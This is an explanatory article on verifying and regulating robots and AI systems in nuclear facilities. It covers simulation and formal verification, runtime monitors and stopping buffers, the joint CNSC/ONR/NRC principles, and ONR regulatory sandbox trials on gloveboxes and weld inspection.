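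In simulation the robot sometimes dropped the part, which nobody had considered when writing the formal model. But the simulated hand dropped things far more often than the real one, which dropped the part only three times when the team had the robot pick it up and carry it 100 times. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each. Twelve handovers failed, seven because of the pressure sensor, three because of the location sensor and two because of the grip.

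Webster and colleagues used these results to correct the simulator. They gave it more realistic weights and materials, made its motion tracking occasionally lose the part, and let the simulated person pull more gently. In one of the 500 new runs, the robot's control program crashed because it could not connect to its motion planner in time, which had not happened in any physical test.

Correcting the formal model took longer. Putting in the measured sensor failure rates changed almost nothing, and the team realised why. They had measured failures per handover, but the model applied the rates to every reading and let the robot try again. Once they allowed each sensor a single verdict per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0 per cent. Adding dropped parts brought it to 88.2 per cent, and adding the crash brought it to 88.0. The result is the product of four success rates, for the pressure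 sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the planner:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

The team tuned both models to the same 100 tests, so the close agreement is less impressive than it looks. With 88 successes in 100 tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 93 per cent. This still shows that BERT 2 meets the laboratory target and probably misses the factory one. The comparison was more useful for the mistakes it exposed: a missing kind of failure, an unrealistic hand and a misapplied failure rate.

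It also exposed a poorly stated requirement. BERT 2 was supposed to hand over the part whenever the person was ready. It did so in all 446 simulated cases but failed in 10 of 98 physical ones. The simulator's automatic check had defined "ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

The opposite requirement, that BERT 2 must not let go if the person is not ready, matters more for safety. It held with probability 1.0 in the formal model. However, the volunteers were ready in every test, so the team could not measure how often the sensors wrongly report a person as ready, and set that rate to zero in the model. The modelled person was also always ready. This result is therefore very weak evidence about what BERT 2 would do with a distracted person.

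### How realistic a simulator has to be

A simulator that overstates how often a robot drops parts may still be good at finding software faults. In *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?*, Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues (2017) examined the triggers and effects of bugs in academic software for outdoor robot navigation, to see whether a simulator with crude physics could reveal them. The white paper reports that only one of the 33 bugs could not be reproduced in such a simulator. Most navigation bugs are apparently logic errors that depend little on physical details such as wheel friction.

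These bugs were already known, though, and reproducing a known bug is easier than finding a new one. A later experiment with a farm robot was a better test because it compared simulated tests with the manufacturer's field tests. In simulation, Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues found most of the software problems that had appeared in the field, including the one behind the majority of failures. They also found a problem that the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed, according to LAAS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a page by the French laboratory where they worked. However, the simulator sometimes produced failures that would not happen in reality, and someone has to sort those out by hand.

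Developers also have to choose what to simulate. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes software that tests ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, by searching for difficult arrangements of obstacles in simulation. The software found failures that manual testing often missed.

One successful run proves little, even in a difficult scene. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* explains that small differences in timing can make a simulated robot pass a test once and fail it the next time with identical inputs. If a bug appears in one run out of ten, a developer needs 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

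### Monitors and the logical barrier

Verification continues after the robot enters service, when a runtime monitor compares what the robot does with a written specification. If the two differ, the monitor can log the failure or alert an operator. In runtime enforcement, the monitor also intervenes, for instance by holding the robot below a speed limit even if the user tries to exceed it. The white paper recommends that the monitor be simpler than the component it checks. The monitor may also need separate hardware, so that one fault cannot disable both.

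The simulated rover in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. Its monitor checks that the rover warns when it finds a cut in a barrel, moves to the next barrel when it finds none, and returns to base for decontamination when gamma radiation is high. Unlike a model checker, a monitor checks only what has happened so far. It can never show that the rover has failed to "eventually" return, because the rover might still do so. In practice a developer would have to add a deadline, such as turning back within five seconds.

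A logical barrier is a simple form of enforcement. The white paper suggests that software could stop a robot in a buffer zone before it reaches a wall or fence, because a robot that gets stuck there might need a person to free it. The buffer has to be wide enough for the robot to stop from its top speed.

Its width is the stopping distance, calculated as for the robot in the drum store, plus a margin. The braking part is *v*²/2*a*, because a robot that slows from speed *v* at a steady rate *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2. With a reaction time *t*, the width is

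*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + margin.

A hypothetical robot has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The reaction time includes the wait for the next sensor reading and the delays in the software and brakes. At top speed, the robot travels 0.24 metres before it starts to slow and another 0.32 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.15 metres for errors in its position and map, the buffer has to be 0.71 metres wide.

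The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed from 0.8 to 1.6 metres per second increases the buffer to 1.91 metres. Halving the speed from 0.8 to 0.4 metres per second reduces the buffer to 0.35 metres, which could matter in a corridor so narrow that the wider buffers along both walls would overlap.

The deceleration needs as much attention as the speed. If dust on the floor halved the deceleration, the robot would need 0.88 metres to stop, even with no position error. It would hit the wall at about 0.4 metres per second, even though the monitor had worked perfectly. Braking trials should therefore use the worst floor the robot will meet.

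### A verified stop for a nuclear robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) applied several of these techniques to the Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled robot they are preparing for routine inspections at a British nuclear site. Standard, unverified navigation software drives the robot. A separate agent monitors the laser scanner and has a single rule: if the robot is too close to an obstacle, stop it. A third program passes driving commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with a speed of zero when the agent signals a stop.

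The requirement in plain English was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The team used a tool called FRET to translate a structured version into temporal logic, and got

G (too close → F stopped).

They then checked the agent with Agent Java PathFinder, a model checker that explores the runs of the agent program itself instead of a separate description of it, and found that the property held. For the program in the middle, they used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier for proving that code meets its specification. They proved that after a stop request only commands for zero speed get through, and that otherwise commands pass unchanged.

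The team next tested the robot in a simulated waste store, where it had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent often had to stop the robot, even after the team had adjusted the navigation software to keep it away from obstacles. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

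The proof covers less than the original requirement. The model checker cannot handle explicit times, so the verified property uses "eventually" instead of "immediately", and an agent that took an hour to respond would satisfy it. Timing is crucial at a distance of 5 centimetres. With an illustrative reaction time of 0.1 seconds and deceleration of 1 m/s², the barrier formula allows a top speed of only 0.23 m/s, with no safety margin.

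The agent also shared a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software, so one fault could affect both. Benjumea and colleagues describe this as a compromise for a prototype and want full separation in a final version. They acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. A verified agent would be more useful for tasks a cut-off cannot do, such as guiding the robot back to the door.

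### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a model of a robot's program may not hold for the program itself. Benjumea and colleagues wrote their Dafny version by hand, but the robot runs a Python program. In the Dafny version, a stop request stays in force until another message cancels it. As they describe the Python program, the robot drives on once it stops receiving new stop signals. If so, the robot would drive on after losing its link to the agent, just as it would if the path were clear. In a safer design, the agent would regularly send an "all clear" and the robot would halt whenever one failed to arrive.

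A property can also hold for the wrong reason. To check the agent, the team replaced the laser scanner with a small program that supplies the agent's beliefs, the facts it treats as true. The published extract supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full program is the same, the property holds trivially, because an agent that never believes it is too close cannot break a rule about being too close. One safeguard is to use the model checker to search for a run in which the agent believes it is too close, and to treat the result as suspect if there is none.

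The agent records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the stop command, without measuring the speed, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed. The published code also compares the scanner's shortest reading with 5 centimetres. A scanner measures from its own position, so if it sits more than 5 centimetres from the robot's edge, and no other code corrects for this, the robot will touch an obstacle before the agent reacts. Benjumea and colleagues say their guarantees cover the agent's internal decisions, but not perception errors, delayed messages or faults in the motors. Evidence on those has to come from sensor tests and braking trials.

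Engineers can verify only the properties they have specified. A robot that never moves would satisfy a rule against collisions, so another rule must require it to complete its task. Stopping may also be the wrong response if the robot is beside a strong source of radiation. Benjumea and colleagues accept that a full safety argument would have to define which states are safe and how the robot recovers from unsafe ones.

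Finally, the tools may be faulty. The white paper gives the example of a testing framework that may contain the same mistakes as the code it tests, such as "=" typed instead of "==". It advises developers to ask how each tool might fail and how that would affect the safety case. If the effect would be serious, they can check the result with an independent tool, or use several accredited tools and compare the errors each finds. Neither Dafny nor the framework that contains the model checker is accredited in Britain's nuclear industry yet. According to Benjumea and colleagues, site licensees or regulators would have to accept both before anyone could rely on them in practice.

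## The principles of the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators

Nobody can yet search every state of a large neural network, as a model checker can for a controller with four rules, so regulators need another basis for accepting such a network. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) look for that basis mainly in the system around the network.

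### Why three regulators wrote one paper

The three agencies began sharing what they knew about new technologies in March 2022 and found that they were all interested in AI, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. They set up a working group that November. Churchill (2024), in *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, lists its members as Kevin Lee of CNSC, Andy White of ONR and Matt Dennis of the NRC. White also co-wrote the 2021 white paper, which may explain some of the similarities between it and the joint paper. The joint paper came out on 5 September 2024. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* calls it the first set of AI principles that nuclear regulators from different countries have written together.

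The three regulators work under different legal systems. ONR mostly sets goals and assesses the dutyholder's argument, while the NRC works from federal regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others may still want to assess it themselves. But the technical questions are the same everywhere, and the agencies hoped to find common ways of evaluating the answers.

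According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three regulators. Any future guidance or rules would go through each agency's usual process. A non-binding paper was probably the only kind they could publish jointly, since a binding one would have had to fit three bodies of law. Following the paper is therefore not enough for a British dutyholder, whose safety case still has to satisfy ONR.

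The regulators define AI as technologies that learn from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Under this definition, the rule-based agents that the white paper favours are not AI, even when they control an autonomous robot, so the joint paper does not cover them. Unlike the white paper, however, it covers software that only gives advice.

### Four regions

The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. The examples in the bottom row of this table are based on the regulators' own, and those in the top row were added as illustrations.

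| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, and people supervise it at most |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one: a program finds old maintenance records for an engineer | Region two: a robot photographs an enclosed store in which it can damage nothing |
| Failure could have a significant effect | Region three: a program helps to design a reactor's safety systems | Region four: a program continuously adjusts how a reactor is controlled or protected |

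Regions three and four differ in how much time engineers have to check a program's output before it takes effect. In region three, they can spend months checking a proposed design before anyone builds it. In region four, a program might change a control setting every second, so they could check each change only afterwards. A region-four system therefore has to work properly, or else more robust systems have to catch its failures. Region three still requires thorough checks, because an unnoticed error could end up in the finished safety system. If several reactors use the same program, they may all get the same error.

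A system can appear to belong in region one and still increase the risk from the reactor. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance data from a power station's turbines and identifies maintenance tasks that could be reduced. It controls nothing, and the turbine is not part of the reactor. But with less maintenance, the turbine may trip (shut down automatically) unnecessarily more often. The reactor then has to trip as well, and each trip is another demand on its protection system.

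As a hypothetical example, if the turbine causes one reactor trip a year and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, the system would be expected to fail about once in 10,000 years. With four trips a year, it would be expected to fail about once in 2,500 years, even though the system itself is unchanged.

The example also shows a weakness in the model, since an operator has to understand such indirect effects before choosing a region. The consultancy Adelard, which wrote two reports on AI for ONR in March 2026, similarly warns in *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) that the category may be hard to determine before a full hazard analysis. It adds that anyone who claims an AI system has no effect on safety functions needs a tangible argument.

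Adelard builds on the four regions by asking whether anyone would notice a failure. Some wrong outputs are obvious, but others are plausible and may go unnoticed until they start to affect other equipment. In its scheme, a system with a minor effect on safety functions poses a low risk if its failures are detectable and a medium risk if they are not. The turbine system would probably count as medium, because a bad recommendation to skip an inspection looks much like a good one. This seems an improvement on the original model, in which an advisory system gets credit for human checks that may not work.

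### Simplicity first

The regulators arrange their principles in five groups: established engineering practice, people and organisations, architecture (how the AI connects to everything around it), the AI's lifecycle, and documentation.

Established practice favours the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse how it might fail. The regulators conclude that AI may be the wrong choice where it would complicate an otherwise straightforward system. Where AI is worth using, they suggest pairing it with the simplest device that can stop an unknown failure from causing harm.

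Existing standards are the starting point, although they were not written with AI in mind. For example, no standard covers an AI system that advises staff in a reactor's control room, but there are standards for control rooms, for safety software and for classifying equipment by its importance to safety. An operator who wants to use such a system should follow these standards where they apply, list the gaps and find a way to manage the risk in each gap.

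Another established practice is defence in depth, which uses several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on a single layer. If two layers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if one in ten of the first layer's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as a shared power supply, both fail together about once in 1,000. The regulators therefore want layers that differ in design and are physically separate. In 2018, ONR's staff had similarly asked robot developers to keep control separate from protection.

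### Integrity from the architecture

The regulators' central argument is about integrity, meaning how far a safety case can rely on a component to do its job. For conventional equipment, engineers can often support a claim such as "fails once in 1,000 demands". CNSC, ONR and NRC say there is currently no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component within a system will fail. This makes it hard to claim any level of integrity for the component, so the integrity "may have to be derived from the architecture". They also say testing alone is not enough, because a complex system has too many internal states to test. In 2026, Adelard still left the frequency of AI failures out of its risk table because it may be too hard to determine, though statisticians may yet find ways to bound the probability.

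The architecture could be applied to a program that sets the flow of cooling water through a heat exchanger. The designer first draws a boundary around the program and decides which sensors it may read and what it may control. A conventional limiter then keeps the flow between 40 and 60 litres per second, so if the program sets the flow to 75, the pump delivers 60. The program runs on its own computer, and the emergency cooling has separate sensors and pumps that the program can't access. Monitors check both the program and the plant for problems, for example a rising error rate in the program or a rising temperature in the plant.

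If engineers can show that every flow between 40 and 60 is safe, they no longer need to know how often the program chooses badly. They still have to consider sequences of flows as well as single values. Adelard warns in its other report for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), that such components can be oversensitive to input noise, which may make their output oscillate. A flow that jumped between 40 and 60 every few seconds might damage the pump even though it stayed within the limits.

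Adelard also points out that limits like these would make a random number generator just as safe as the AI. The dutyholder therefore also has to show that the AI is useful enough to justify choosing it over a conventional controller. Otherwise the risk may be tolerable but is not as low as reasonably practicable.

The limiter can fail too, and here the argument from architecture needs some care. Suppose the program issues 1,000 commands a year and the limiter lets through one unsafe command in 10,000. Engineers who know nothing about the program must assume that every command is unsafe, so one gets through about every ten years:

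1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year.

If they could show that only one command in 1,000 was unsafe, the figure would improve to one in 10,000 years. But nobody can support such a claim about the AI's reliability. A better design disconnects the program as soon as the limiter blocks a command. If staff reconnect it no more than once a year, the figure is again about one in 10,000 years, without any assumption about the AI. In the turbine example too, an unreliable component can wear out a good safeguard by calling on it too often. Adelard says research is still needed on the evidence that AI failures won't put undue stress on safety systems.

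Many outputs have no simple safe range. A robot's plan may consist of twenty movements that are each harmless but together topple a stack of drums. Monitors can check the AI's surroundings, its internal state or its behaviour, but Adelard finds limits to all three. It may be infeasible to check automatically whether the lighting suits an image classifier. The AI's confidence score for its own answer is not a probability and should not go into a reliability calculation. A conventional monitor is unlikely to be able to work out the right answer every time, because if it could, the operator could use it instead of the AI. Monitors are most promising where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A program that proposes a thousand poor designs and one excellent one is useful if ordinary engineering software can pick out the excellent one.

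The regulators also recommend building the AI from small modules, each with one clear function. Engineers can then trace a fault to its module and contain it there, which is difficult with a single large model. The drawback is that a module looks easy to reuse, even in conditions it wasn't built for. For example, an operator might take a fire-detection program from an auxiliary building and install it in a room full of safety equipment. The regulators advise checking whether the new conditions match those in which the developer trained and tested the program.

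### Between distrust and complacency

When a monitor disconnects an AI system, a person usually has to take over. Reactor operators trust their meters because the meters are reliable and predictable. Operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and see when it misbehaves, but they cannot do this with most AI systems.

The regulators worry that staff may distrust the AI and second-guess everything it does. An AI system that checks a pump every hour and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of its checks would produce about 88 false alarms a year, and staff might then ignore a real alarm. The regulators also worry that staff may come to trust the AI completely and stop watching it because it is usually right. Adelard adds that people may build this trust on easy cases, where the AI does well, and then extend it to hard ones. If a safety case counts the operator as a layer of defence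 in depth, either reaction removes that layer.

The remedy is to design for an appropriate level of trust. The regulators want developers to settle how much operators need to know, who decides that a person should intervene, how control passes to that person and when it may return to the AI. The display may need to show how uncertain the AI is. Operators also need training in how the AI fails, and they must keep the qualifications to do the job without it. Adelard is sceptical of AI systems' explanations of their own output. It argues that these help only if they are correct and the operator understands them, and it thinks current methods do not achieve this.

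Safety assurance has to continue for as long as the system is in use. The plant changes, sensors age, and the training data gradually becomes less representative, a problem called data drift. Retraining can correct this but can also introduce new errors. The regulators therefore want automated monitoring for drift and careful control of each retraining. The safety documentation should explain how the AI may fail, how a failure could spread, and either why the plant can tolerate the consequences or which independent system manages them.

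### Agreement and disagreement with the white paper

Much of this follows the RAIN white paper of 2021. The limiter on the cooling water is what the white paper calls a governor, and both documents recommend using simple, separate components to check complicated ones. Both also caution that testing alone may not be enough.

The joint paper is more permissive than the white paper about the components behind the governor. The white paper accepts opaque learned components only where they are necessary, and calls for high-level decisions to be made in a form that engineers can verify. The three regulators accept that many AI systems are black boxes and ask whether the rest of the plant can cope with them. They also list the ability to retrain on new experience as a benefit of AI, whereas the white paper advises against learning during operation unless it is absolutely necessary. Adelard agrees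 with the white paper on this point. A safety case for a system that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

The regulators are also more tolerant of residual harm than the white paper, which calls for proof that a robot cannot hurt nearby people "under any circumstance". For example, when a robot replaces a worker's hands in a glovebox, the regulators accept that the risk of the AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the worker avoids. Weighing one risk against another in this way is closer to British law than the white paper's approach is. But the regulators also say that some failures would be so serious that any use of AI would be very hard to justify.

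A limiter protects the plant from a program's bad decisions but doesn't improve them. That may be enough for a program that fine-tunes a flow of water. The white paper's demand that decisions be verifiable still matters where no single response is always safe.

### What the regulators have issued since

The three agencies have not turned the joint paper into rules. In December 2024 Churchill described ideas for a second paper, which might have covered robots, drones and remote operation. Two years later, the NRC's account of its international work lists only the first. The NRC is instead writing a paper with French and German bodies that sets out a framework for using and evaluating language software in nuclear oversight. Each body contributes case studies, and the American part centres on experience from operating plants, such as reports of events. The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence"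 on its web pages, after a presidential order of September 2026.

In October 2024 the NRC also published a review of its regulations and guides, which it found generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. An opinion piece, Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, objects that the United States, unlike other nuclear powers, has not updated its regulations for AI. This contrast is doubtful at least for Britain, where Adelard judged in 2026 that the work was still in its early stages. A later Fierce Network article welcomes the NRC's new research on AI as a significant change, though not a complete reversal.

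International bodies have mostly published advice and examples. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), a technical report by the United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes adoption as still largely limited to pilot projects. In April 2026 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency released a report on a project in which participants wrote a mock safety case for AI that monitors a power station in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). CNSC supported the project. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists follow-up actions that include managing the remaining risk through defence in depth, as the three regulators had proposed.

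Britain has the clearest opportunity to give the three regulators' principles more force. ONR published the results of a seven-month trial with industry (ONR, 2026) and consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles from 27 July to 18 September. The consultation announcement, reproduced in nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), does not mention AI. Adelard wants ONR to revise the Safety Assessment Principles for AI and to break down any high-level AI principles into claims that evidence can support. But Adelard places the revision in the second phase of its plan and thinks the industry has barely begun the first, so the edition due in December 2026 may come too early for that revision.

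## Two trials of the principles on mock nuclear safety cases

ONR published the results of its second trial in 2026. In both trials, ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, worked with nuclear companies on mock safety cases for particular uses of AI. These regulatory sandboxes let companies get a regulator's opinion before they applied for anything, and let the regulators practise judging AI without having to make a decision. The first trial, in 2023, contributed to the joint paper with the American and Canadian regulators.

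### The 2023 pilot

A panel of experts that first met in March 2022 thought that the regulators would learn more from specific uses of AI than from AI in general. Its members proposed examples, scored them and chose two: a robotic glovebox, and software that analyses plant data to help show that important structures are sound.

The government's Regulators' Pioneer Fund gave £170,950, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published*. An industry forum for control and instrumentation paid Adelard to write the mock cases and help run the workshops. Contributors included EDF Energy, Rolls-Royce, Sellafield, UKAEA and five universities.

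The organisers had planned three workshops covering the safety cases in increasing detail. They realised that this plan might reveal serious problems only near the end, according to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. Instead, they held a "sprint" workshop to pick the four hardest topics for each use, then "deep dives" into them. The Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years, told them to expect many applications to fail. Groups of about 15 people worked best. Up to 60 people came to the closing event, according to ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023).

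### The glovebox, claim by claim

Technicians currently process highly radioactive material by hand in gloveboxes. In the trial, robot arms did this work. Either a person drove the arms remotely while the AI pushed back on the controls to prevent collisions, or the AI did the whole task while a person supervised from a distance. The main hazards were a leak and harm to the operator.

Adelard's mock case has this structure:

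- The system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
  - Satisfying the requirements implies that the system is acceptable in these ways.
    - The safety, security and environmental requirements are sufficiently defined.
  - The system meets its requirements.
    - It meets them initially.
    - It will meet them in the future.

The argument replaces the vague claim that the system is "acceptably safe" with one that engineers can check, that it "meets its requirements". This works only if meeting the requirements makes the system safe. If a requirement is missing, the robot can pass every test and still be dangerous, so the case needs a separate claim that the requirements are sufficient.

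A UKAEA robotics programme tried to establish that claim in a more detailed safety case for the sandbox. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) imagined adding AI to a real test glovebox with two robot arms. The AI would find a sample with cameras, then cut, clean and package it. For each decision, the team listed what the robot might do and compared the actual situation with the robot's information about it. In one hazardous scenario, an arm carrying an object continues on its path although its own mounting frame is in the way. The collision could damage the frame and breach the glovebox, so the team required that a travelling arm "shall maintain safe separation" from the frame. In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool and spreads contamination, so the team also required the correct tool to be attached.

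"Safe separation" still has to be defined as a specific distance before anyone can test it. For an arm that moves at 0.25 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and slows at 1 metre per second squared, the stopping-distance formula gives about 6 centimetres, plus an allowance for errors in the arm's position.

Mulvana and colleagues had no systematic way to show that they had considered every relevant condition, and relied on peer review. They narrowed the analysis to four tasks because there were so many possible situations, and the case was still only about 40 per cent complete when they wrote. They expected an AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. They also found that simple automation could easily replace a significant number of the autonomous decisions. This supports one of the pilot's main findings, that a dutyholder should state the benefits of AI clearly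 and compare it with conventional technology.

To support the claim that the glovebox meets its requirements initially, the workshop participants wanted evidence from real tests, evidence of how the arms might fail, and a comparison of the greatest force the arms can exert with the force the glovebox can withstand. They did not think anyone could yet quantify the AI's reliability, and they worried that trying to do so would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have serious consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise setting the AI's probability of failure to 1.

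The comparison of forces then becomes the most important evidence. If an arm can push with at most 200 newtons and every part of the glovebox withstands 600, the AI's wrong movements won't break the glovebox, however often they happen. A sharp tool in the arm's grip complicates this because it concentrates the force on a small area. The group thought the key change for autonomous operation would be to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand every force the arm could produce in a fault. Designers could also weaken the arm or arrange the space so that the arm can't hit the walls.

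It is sensible to design the safeguards as if the AI always fails, but that doesn't make a poor AI acceptable. Frequent mistakes by the AI can wear out a safeguard, as with the limiter on the cooling water, and Anderson and Dennis add that the operator may start to ignore or disable it.

The group also considered using a robot's operating record as evidence for modest reliability claims. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence, the robot would have to run without a failure for nearly three and a half years in conditions like those in the glovebox.

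If the AI fails, the system should automatically enter a safe state that gives the operator time to decide what to do. Participants in the sprint workshop had asked whether the glovebox has any safe state. The regulators' examples, a "safe or slow mode", do not specify what an arm should do when it is holding a half-cut sample.

The claim about the future has to allow for drift, as motors age and lighting changes. The group therefore wanted the operator to define the conditions in which the AI may work, monitor them, and control changes to the training data as carefully as changes to equipment. Separate monitors should detect side effects, such as more dust or waste than expected. Some tests that manufacturers normally do in the factory may have to take place on site, under the real lighting. The group found there may be no established good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing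 AI systems in service.

It recommended freezing the algorithm, in line with the white paper's advice against online learning. A system that keeps learning might be useful as an aid with no safety role, but it could conflict with ONR's guidance on two licence conditions, one for modifications to existing plant and one for operating instructions.

### From adviser to supervisor

Human inspectors, helped by models, find about 90 per cent of the defects in a plant's structures. An AI adviser could recommend places to inspect. An AI supervisor could also decide that a place needs no inspection. This would save effort and radiation dose, but nobody would then look there for a defect that the AI had missed.

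The group wanted operators to introduce the AI in phases. It would begin as an adviser on equipment with no safety significance, perhaps alongside the existing method, and gain authority as experience accumulated. The pace should depend on how much authority the AI has, how serious a failure would be, and whether the AI continues to learn. Operators should also compare its output with a benchmark, such as a fixed model, for as long as the benchmark remains valid.

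Several models could also vote, for instance by reporting a defect whenever two out of four detect it. If each model detects 80 per cent of defects and misses the rest independently of the others, this rule will catch about 97 per cent. Models trained on the same pictures will tend to miss the same defects, so the real figure would probably be lower.

ONR was willing to let machine learning support a safety case more directly for less critical components. For the most critical ones, it thought machine learning could hardly be the main argument but might show how much margin a component has.

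If an operator transfers a model to a new task or phase of operation, the regulators advise assuming that the old training data is inadequate until someone shows otherwise. An operator would therefore need new evidence before using a model trained on one reactor's inspection data to advise on another's.

The group wanted users to begin with "a spirit of distrust" towards the AI. It also thought that operators might eventually have to justify overruling the AI. That requirement could give the AI more authority than its formal role as an adviser implies, because agreeing with it would take less work than disagreeing.

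The regulators thought the two sets of deep-dive topics were very different and took this as a reason to prefer principles to detailed rules. The difference is smaller than they suggest, since both sets include later changes to the AI and the way people work with it. Two examples are also limited evidence for choosing a regulatory approach.

### Dose, clean-up costs and growth

Some reasons for using AI on nuclear sites concern safety. A robot can take a technician's place next to radioactive material, and faster clean-up reduces the time old waste spends in ageing buildings. ONR also gave economic reasons in its bid for a second trial, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025). The first benefit it listed was support for the government's growth agenda, and it estimated that better characterisation of waste alone could save several hundred million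 pounds.

Nuclear companies had told ONR that uncertainty about regulation discouraged them from innovating. They avoided new technology because it could delay a project, even when they had no particular safety objection to it. ONR proposed to develop a rating of an AI system's "regulatory readiness", based on factors such as how well people understand its failures and whether independent safeguards exist. The final report postponed wider frameworks of this kind, with a target date of the end of 2026.

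The government's Regulatory Innovation Office awarded ONR £261,028. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the programme "isn't about cutting safety corners".

In November 2025, during the second trial, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce strengthened the economic argument. The Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It argued that the system punishes failure but cannot reward success, so regulators and companies protect themselves by following elaborate procedures. It also thought that companies with little competition had little reason to resist costly demands. The Taskforce wanted the industry to make the most of digital technology, including AI as a tool for safety experts, and cited the ONR sandbox as a success.

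The UK government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations and promised to implement them by the end of 2027. It plans to give ONR a legal objective to support growth, climate and national security goals, and to merge ONR with the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. It also plans a digital programme that will promote AI-enabled safety analysis.

Its main example of excessive caution is ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government says the target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit, but it is keeping the standard model of radiation risk, in which even the smallest dose carries some risk. On a common estimate of a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts carries a risk of one in a million, so avoiding that dose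 has a very small benefit. The dispute is over how much a site should pay for it.

These motives affect how a dutyholder argues for AI. ONR's report on the second trial, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), says that safety submissions should seek to capture strategic benefits and consider risk over the system's whole lifetime. This is reasonable when a robot helps to empty a leaking building sooner. But a cheaper inspection does not by itself reduce anyone's risk, so a safety case should keep cost savings separate from safety benefits.

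### Weld radiographs and nuclear waste

ONR recruited partners through an open invitation on LinkedIn and a forum for the industry's heads of innovation, according to its freedom of information response (ONR, 2026). The launch meeting was on 7 October 2025. Each use then went through a two-hour technical workshop and a half-day sprint, both online, and a one-day deep dive in person. ONR says more than 20 people from ten organisations took part.

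| | 2023 pilot | 2025–26 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | £170,950 | £261,028 |
| Duration | Eight months | Seven months |
| Uses | Robotic glovebox; structural integrity | Weld radiographs; nuclear waste |
| Examples | Chosen and adapted by a panel | Projects that four dutyholders are considering |
| Role of the AI | Moves robot arms or guides inspections | Classifies or measures what a camera or X-ray shows |

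The mock cases kept the claims that requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that it will meet them in the future. The companies brought real projects, so the discussions could cover actual performance targets.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, want AI to examine radiographs of welds. One component separates films with defects from clear ones, and another decides which defects need action. A radiographer then reviews all the films with defects that need action but only a sample of the cleared ones. The estimated saving is about £20 million for a typical new power station.

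The target is to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects, with 95 per cent confidence. A defect is detected only if both components catch it, so each must catch about 95 per cent (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90). The simplest way to show that the system meets the target is to test it on 29 actionable defects, all of which it must find. If it misses one, it must find 45 out of 46. Collecting even this many defects is hard, because high manufacturing standards make them rare. ONR suggests that developers consider artificial images or data from other applications, but a test on those gives weaker evidence about real welds.

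The developers trained and tested their models on images of each type of defect, with no images of sound welds. Such a test can show how many defects the system catches, but it gives little information about how often the system raises a false alarm on a sound weld.

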